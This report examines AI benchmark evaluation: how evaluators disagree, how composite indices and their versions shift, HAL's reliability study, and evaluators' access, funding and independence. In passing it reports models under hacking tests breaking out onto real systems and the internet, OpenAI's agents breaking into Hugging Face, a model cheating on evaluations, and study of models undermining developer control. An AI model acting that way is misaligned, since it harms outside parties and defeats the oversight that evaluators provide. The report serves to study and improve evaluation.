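The 7.2% is a share of the roughly 900 pairs (1.8% of the corpus) that had more than one reporting party, so about 65 pairs had a disagreement. The 51.9% is a share of the 181 groups in which at least two organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. The scores disagreed in 94 of these groups. One pair can have several metrics, so about 65 pairs can produce 94 disagreements.

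The 181 groups can come from at most 181 pairs, so about 700 of the 900 pairs had no scores that the team could compare. The 7.2% seems to count all of these pairs as free of disagreement, so it greatly underestimates how often two evaluators differ. Among the pairs with comparable scores, at least a third had a disagreement. The 51.9% is the better estimate, but it comes from 181 groups in a corpus of about 102,000 results, and those groups may not be typical.

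Both figures depend on what counts as a disagreement. Reuel and colleagues flag a group if its highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points for a score out of 100. The rule does not account for sampling error. On HAL's board of 50 tasks, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 14 points apart, and the rule would flag them if they had come from different organisations. With 10,000 questions, a four-point gap would be far beyond chance but would not be flagged.

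Some disagreements may also arise because different models were compared under the same name. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro when Hugging Face tested it and 61.8% when Arcadia Impact did. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't say which one either organisation tested. The 41-point gap is probably due to a difference in models rather than in testing methods.

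#### Biases of the corpus

The corpus covers only language models, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. It is still growing and incomplete, and Reuel and colleagues expect the missing results to differ systematically from those they have. They list GPT-5's FrontierMath score as reported only by the developer, but Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself, so the corpus is probably missing an outside score.

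Errors in matching benchmarks can push the results either way. If the software treats one benchmark as two, each organisation's score looks like the only one for its benchmark, and the 98.2% comes out too high. If it treats two benchmarks as one, it creates disagreements that don't exist. The software is 77.4% accurate on benchmark names, so both errors could be common.

### How a composite index is made

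Many readers look only at a composite index, not at individual benchmarks. The simplest kind is an average. Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index averaged ten benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. An average works if evaluators have run every model on every benchmark, but this is rarely true over several years, because they stop running old benchmarks and never run old models on the new ones.

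The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed for such gaps. Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from all the scores it has. The method is a relative of the one CAISI uses, but works with scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It can be written as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope, which says how quickly scores rise with ability. The fitting procedure looks for values of C, D and s that bring the expected scores close to the real ones.

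On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 73%, and one with an ability of 160 should score 88%. Between 180 and 190, the expected score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The ECI needs harder benchmarks as models improve because a large gain in ability barely changes the score near the top of a benchmark. It can link old and new benchmarks because some models have been run on both. If a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, this suggests that the new one is harder, and the ECI can use that difference to place models that have been run on only one of the two on the same scale.

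Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales some scores so that the score expected from random guessing becomes zero and, where it knows how many questions are faulty, the highest achievable score becomes 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a model could legitimately score at most 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. This assumes that models can't pass faulty tasks, which is plausible for mathematics problems with wrong reference answers but did not hold for the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified.

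The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own figures for 14. Developers may publish only their best results, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this could bias the index. It argues that its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the problem because their results are published whatever the outcome.

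The defence is reasonable for recent models, because nearly all of the 14 benchmarks are older tests of language and knowledge, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, which mainly help place older models. The defence is weaker for leaderboards that accept submissions, because developers choose what to submit.

Scores on Epoch AI's index have no meaning on their own, because Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch says a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The index now includes METR's time horizons, so agreement between the two is no longer independent confirmation.

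A model's ECI can also change even if nobody retests the model. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new scores for other models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, with it, the estimated ability of every model that took it. The changes are usually slight, but a quoted ECI should include its date. A single number also does not show a model's particular strengths. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can receive a low ECI, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking.

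### Index versions

Changes to Artificial Analysis's index have been much larger. The table shows three versions from 2026.

| Version | Highest score | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 51 (GPT-5.2) | – |
| 4.1.1 (August) | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 63 |
| 4.3 (September) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 51 |

Claude Opus 5's score fell from 63 to 51 in a month because the index became harder. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by two points, 53 to 51, but comparing Astra's score with Opus 5's old score would put Astra well behind. Comparing Opus 5's new score with GPT-5.2's old score would likewise make Opus 5 look no better than GPT-5.2.

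Even a small update can change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grader models and moved to a newer version of one benchmark, and scores rose slightly. According to the change log it posted on X, version 4.3 introduced the harder Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a test of automating business tasks.

Readers can't convert old scores to new ones by subtracting a constant. Willison (2026) reported in mid-August that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had 53 points. In September, Artificial Analysis gave it 36, a loss of 17 points, while Claude Opus 5 lost 12. If both August scores came from version 4.1.1, the gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 15 without any change to either model. That increase is not evidence of progress, though the new tests may be closer to real work, in which case 15 is the better estimate of the gap.

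Artificial Analysis's index has since reached version 5.0.1. Careful users keep the versions apart. Raschka, for example, labels the version in his gallery of model designs. He also warns readers not to reconstruct the official total from the category summary he shows beside it.

### HAL's pause and its work on reliability

A leaderboard can also mislead because it is out of date. In their 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues complained that slow evaluations often left leaderboards without the latest models. HAL's harness is much faster, but HAL has now fallen behind too. According to its front page, the team has stopped adding models while it studies reliability, and every model in its lists of top agents dates from 2025. The best score on its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified is still 72%, while Vals AI's best on the full benchmark is 97%. A reader who went directly to that HAL board could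 mistake 72% for the current state of the art.

The team began studying reliability because success rates were rising quickly while agents still failed in everyday use. It wanted to know whether an agent that solves a task once will solve it again, and whether the agent can detect its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

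| Dimension | How the team measures it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs each task five times and compares the outcomes, steps and costs |
| Robustness | Rewords the instructions, changes data formats or makes tools fail at random, then compares the score with the normal one |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is and compares the answer with the result |
| Safety | Has a model read the transcript for broken rules and rate the harm |

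The overall score is the average of the first three. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA and on 26 TAU-bench airline tasks that other researchers had found to be free of errors. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose far more than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the team reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

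The way the team builds the score explains part of the flat trend. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, so that third of the score has little room to improve. Agents also get credit for consistency when they fail every time, and the agent with the lowest accuracy has the fifth-highest consistency of outcomes. The team chose this deliberately to measure reliability separately from ability, so an agent with a high reliability score isn't necessarily useful.

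The formula for consistency of outcomes is a good example of upkeep done in public. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, then

consistency = (2p − 1)²

On this measure, an agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The draft used a different formula, which gave 0 whenever the five results were not all the same. Four readers independently noticed the error, and Princeton University explained it on the tracker and thanked them by name. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan had reported a range of 30% to 75% for this measure in an article on the draft in *New Paper*. Those figures, which are still online, were too low. The tracker now shows 55% to 87%, though new models and other repairs may account for some of the difference.

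Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds half the time at random should get a consistency score of 0. With only five runs, however, it will sometimes succeed or fail four or five times by luck, so its average score is 0.2. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between evaluators who use the same number of runs.

Besides the online copies, the team's audit of the GAIA scaffold showed that agents could open a file containing the correct answer and see the benchmark's name in file paths. The team fixed both problems for the reliability study, along with a bug that made the agent fail every task that included an Excel spreadsheet. The leading GAIA scores on HAL's paused board come from the same generalist scaffold, so they may be too high because of the leaks or too low because of the bug. HAL mentions neither the leaks nor the bug on its front page.

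Rabanser and colleagues name several limits of their study, including that it used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each. They also give reasons why their view that progress is slow could be wrong. Accuracy might become so high that unpredictable failures hardly matter, although they think this would take accuracy of 99.9% or more where the stakes are high. If the trend in the draft continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They doubt the trend will continue that way, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

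Pausing the board was probably a good use of a small team's time, because several other evaluators publish accuracy scores for new models but few run every task five times and then again under changed conditions. The work is expensive, as the 14 models in the draft required about 500 complete benchmark runs. It also still lags behind new releases. The final version came out without Claude Opus 4.8, which the team had not yet had a chance to test.

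### How announcements and the press use outside scores

Developers can choose which outside scores to publicise, much as they do with their own. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced ARC Prize's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Some news reports then compared this with an older model's 7.8%, which came from a different scaffold. In the same month, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 points on its index, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Both results may be accurate, but the ARC-AGI-3 score suggests a huge leap, while the index suggests a tie for first place. The index covers many kinds of work, so it is a better guide than ARC-AGI-3, a single benchmark, for someone choosing a general-purpose model.

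Commentators often repeat an index score without giving its version. On August 17, 2026, Willison wrote that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 points on Artificial Analysis's index. He called it "truly astonishing" that this was only one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The comparison was reasonable at the time. Three weeks later, version 4.3 of the index gave 40 points to the largest Qwen 3.8 model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. A reader who compared that score with the one in Willison's post, without knowing that they came from different versions, would conclude that the small model beats the largest one by 12 points.

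## Access, money and independence

An outside evaluator needs access to a model and money to run it. The developer controls the model and sometimes provides part of the money. If the evaluator tests the model before release, the developer may also influence when and how much the evaluator can publish.

### Kinds of access

| Access | What it allows | What the developer can withhold or delay |
|---|---|---|
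| Downloadable weights | Running the model on the evaluator's own machines, for as long as it likes | The weights of its best models |
| Public API | Testing what customers use, at any time after release | The API itself on release day; the model's full reasoning |
| Early access | Testing before release, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Time, the final version, permission to publish |
| Employee-like access | Studying training and internal use, and questioning staff | Whatever the agreement excludes |

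Public leaderboards rely mostly on downloadable weights and public APIs. An evaluator normally doesn't need a special agreement to use either, and anyone who doubts a score can pay to run the same test. Developers still have some influence, because they decide when a new model reaches the API.

Early access has depended on the developer's goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that evaluations were voluntary and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access.

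### Tests before release

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers of o3 early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. The testers it named were METR, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. OpenAI had also worked with the American and British government institutes.

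Time is often the tightest limit. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and had four days in the end, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. With less time for elicitation, evaluators may miss dangerous abilities.

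Even with unlimited time to test the finished model, an outside evaluator would miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't test by sending prompts to a model.

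Outside evaluators may also need permission to publish. OpenAI has confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, and in September 2026 it published seven principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is reasonable when a report would show attackers an unfixed weakness. It is harder to justify for an ordinary low score, because waiting even a few weeks can mean that a bad result appears only after the release it concerns.

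Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

Letting developers block reports can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, 40 of them unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see 80 reports, 20 of them unfavourable, and conclude that evaluators find serious problems 25% of the time instead of 40%.

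METR has handled the problem by publishing its terms alongside its findings. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies then approved which non-public information could appear. METR states at the top of the report that the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted.

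METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger from AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence behind its judgement: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original review next to the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can see where METR relied on the private evidence and how its review changed, though they can't inspect the evidence itself.

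### Money and ownership

The best-known funding dispute concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. Epoch AI gave a full account only in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3's score on the benchmark. It said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with others, especially the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI also planned a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

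Access to the solutions was arguably a bigger problem than the money. A funder that has seen the answers could raise its model's score even if the evaluator is honest, and an outside run on the same problems would not reveal this. Despite the funding, Epoch AI published a score for the public version of o3 that was well below OpenAI's headline figure.

Epoch AI now says on its benchmarking hub that philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of this work. The hub refers readers to a separate page on dedicated grants and commissioned work for particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI still accepts commissions but now discloses them. A note beside each affected score would be better, because few people who look up a score will also read about its funding.

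HAL's support is easier to find because Princeton University lists it on the front page, naming Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programmes as funders and thanking OpenAI and Google for API credits. The results do not obviously favour the donors. OpenAI's models lead five of the nine boards outright, Anthropic's lead three, the two companies tie on one, and Google's lead none. These rankings are weak evidence either way, because nobody knows what the boards would look like without the credits.

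Credits are more likely to affect which models an evaluator can afford to test. Cost kept Claude Opus 4.1 off one of HAL's benchmarks, for example. A developer that gives credits removes that obstacle for its own models, and an evaluator short of money will tend to run those models more often and in more configurations. The extra runs could raise a model's top score on a leaderboard, even if nobody intends it.

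METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their staff, but the companies give it access to their products and some free computing power. According to NPR, METR disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since set up a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

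Scale AI has a more direct tie to a developer it evaluates. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale still runs public leaderboards that include Meta's models, and a Meta model leads its SWE-Bench Pro board. That result may be accurate, but other developers have reported higher scores, so Meta's lead depends on which models Scale has run and how it configured them. An evaluator partly owned by a developer should publish its rules for choosing and configuring models, or have someone else run the owner's models.

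### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A developer can also mislead an honest evaluator by submitting a different model from the one it releases. LMArena is a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which ranked second. That rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, but the weights it let people download were for a different version.

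Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers missed it. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge the answers themselves, and updated its leaderboard policies to emphasise fair and reproducible evaluation. It then added the released version, which ranked around 32nd.

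LMArena had counted the votes correctly, and the only error was that the model it tested differed from the public version. The same mismatch can occur in agent benchmarks and any other test of a model that a developer supplies privately. The simplest protection is for the evaluator to label the score as preliminary until it has repeated the test on the released version.

### Evaluators' own safeguards

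Independent evaluators can still run tests unsafely. In 2026, models that Irregular was testing for hacking ability reached real companies' systems. OpenAI has also described incidents at two outside testing partners, in which its models got onto the public internet during hacking tests with reduced safeguards. It attributed the incidents to how the tests were set up and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities.

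A contractor that tests a model with reduced safeguards has to contain it as carefully as the developer would. Containment also matters for the scores, because an agent that leaves the test environment may not be doing the task the evaluator intended. Evaluators who test hacking ability should therefore publish how they isolate their agents, along with their other settings, and have someone else check the isolation before the first run.

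### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

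More than 100 people, including the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. They say companies should be able to request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as privacy or security. The letter also says an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

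Anthropic's first embedded evaluator seems to fail that last condition. On the day the letter came out, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the evaluator and said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR noted that neither company addressed this conflict of interest in its press release. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

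The second agreement was stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says the company has begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

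Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI announced its own pilot, with four organisations, on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares its main terms with those of METR's work at Anthropic. A dash means no data.

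| Evaluator | Developer | Size and length | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or, usually, architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
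| METR | OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team may explain publicly what limited its work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,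 Apollo can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the four organisations good choices, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to speak to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports both sides.

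Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that a company with this much control over an investigation can't call it independent. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) This argument seems too strong for Apollo, which can report a refusal and say how redactions affect its conclusions. It fits Goodfire better, since the main readers of Goodfire's findings are the people whose work Goodfire is examining.

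### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection in its title. An evaluator with full access can still learn little, or learn a lot and be unable to show it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is an example of the first problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit then spent six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

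A small calculation shows why volume matters. If an evaluator reads n transcripts at random and finds no misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about

3 / n

Even after 300 clean transcripts, the rate of problems could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases in a training run with a million attempts. Embedded evaluators can do better by using a company's monitoring records to search where problems are most likely, but they then depend on the quality of that monitoring. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

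METR's November report on Anthropic illustrates the second problem. Using internal data and interviews, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons may be good, but readers have to rely largely on METR's word for the central figure.

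*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. This is useful because evaluators reporting on a specific claim have to state what evidence would have counted against it. But a developer that writes all the claims could leave out the awkward ones, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

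### How an audit differs from a benchmark run

In a benchmark run, an evaluator gives a model fixed tasks and reports a score that other evaluators can try to reproduce. In an audit, the auditor uses documents, interviews and its own tests to check whether a company's claims and practices hold up, then gives a reasoned opinion. Readers can't learn from a benchmark score whether a developer monitors its agents, or from an audit which model is best at repairing software. Independence matters more in an audit, because outsiders usually can't repeat it.

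NPR reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 cover auditors. No one has to enrol to run a public benchmark, but the 2025 text of the California bill would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. The agency would publish information about the auditors and take reports of misconduct.

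### Does dependence spoil the findings?

Critics argue that evaluators can't be fully independent of companies that control their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, says that evaluators and AI companies share a culture and often know each other's staff. SecureBio's four days and the approval rule for Anthropic's lowest tier support the critics' view.

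An evaluator that depends on a developer might exaggerate a model's abilities as easily as play down its risks. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that an alarming finding can suit a developer, because a model that is dangerously good at something is also impressive. Developers can promote such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in their own reports.

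The opposing view is that evaluators do better work when they cooperate with developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that tests by CAISI and UK AISI led to concrete improvements in its systems. Both organisations represent developers' interests, so their statements are weak evidence on their own.

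Particular cases provide better evidence. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, work that would not have been possible through a public API. Access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning helped METR investigate the model, and METR still reported the model's cheating despite the cooperation. CAISI avoided giving GLM-5.2 an unfairly low mathematics score by using the prompt that Z.ai recommended.

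Published methods have helped in a different way, by letting outsiders find mistakes. Outsiders found the faulty consistency formula in the HAL team's reliability study and the weakness of the team's CORE-Bench scaffold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends approaches to outside evaluation, but a developer's agreement with good principles is less useful than a transcript or setting that somebody can check.

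None of these cases shows an evaluator changing a score to please a developer. The documented harm came from restrictions on what evaluators could test, how long they had and what readers learned about the testing. When a released model is tested on a public benchmark, a second evaluator can check the result cheaply by buying API access and running the tasks again. Readers have no such check for an unreleased model, so a report on one deserves more weight if its evaluator could publish without approval and says what it was unable to see.
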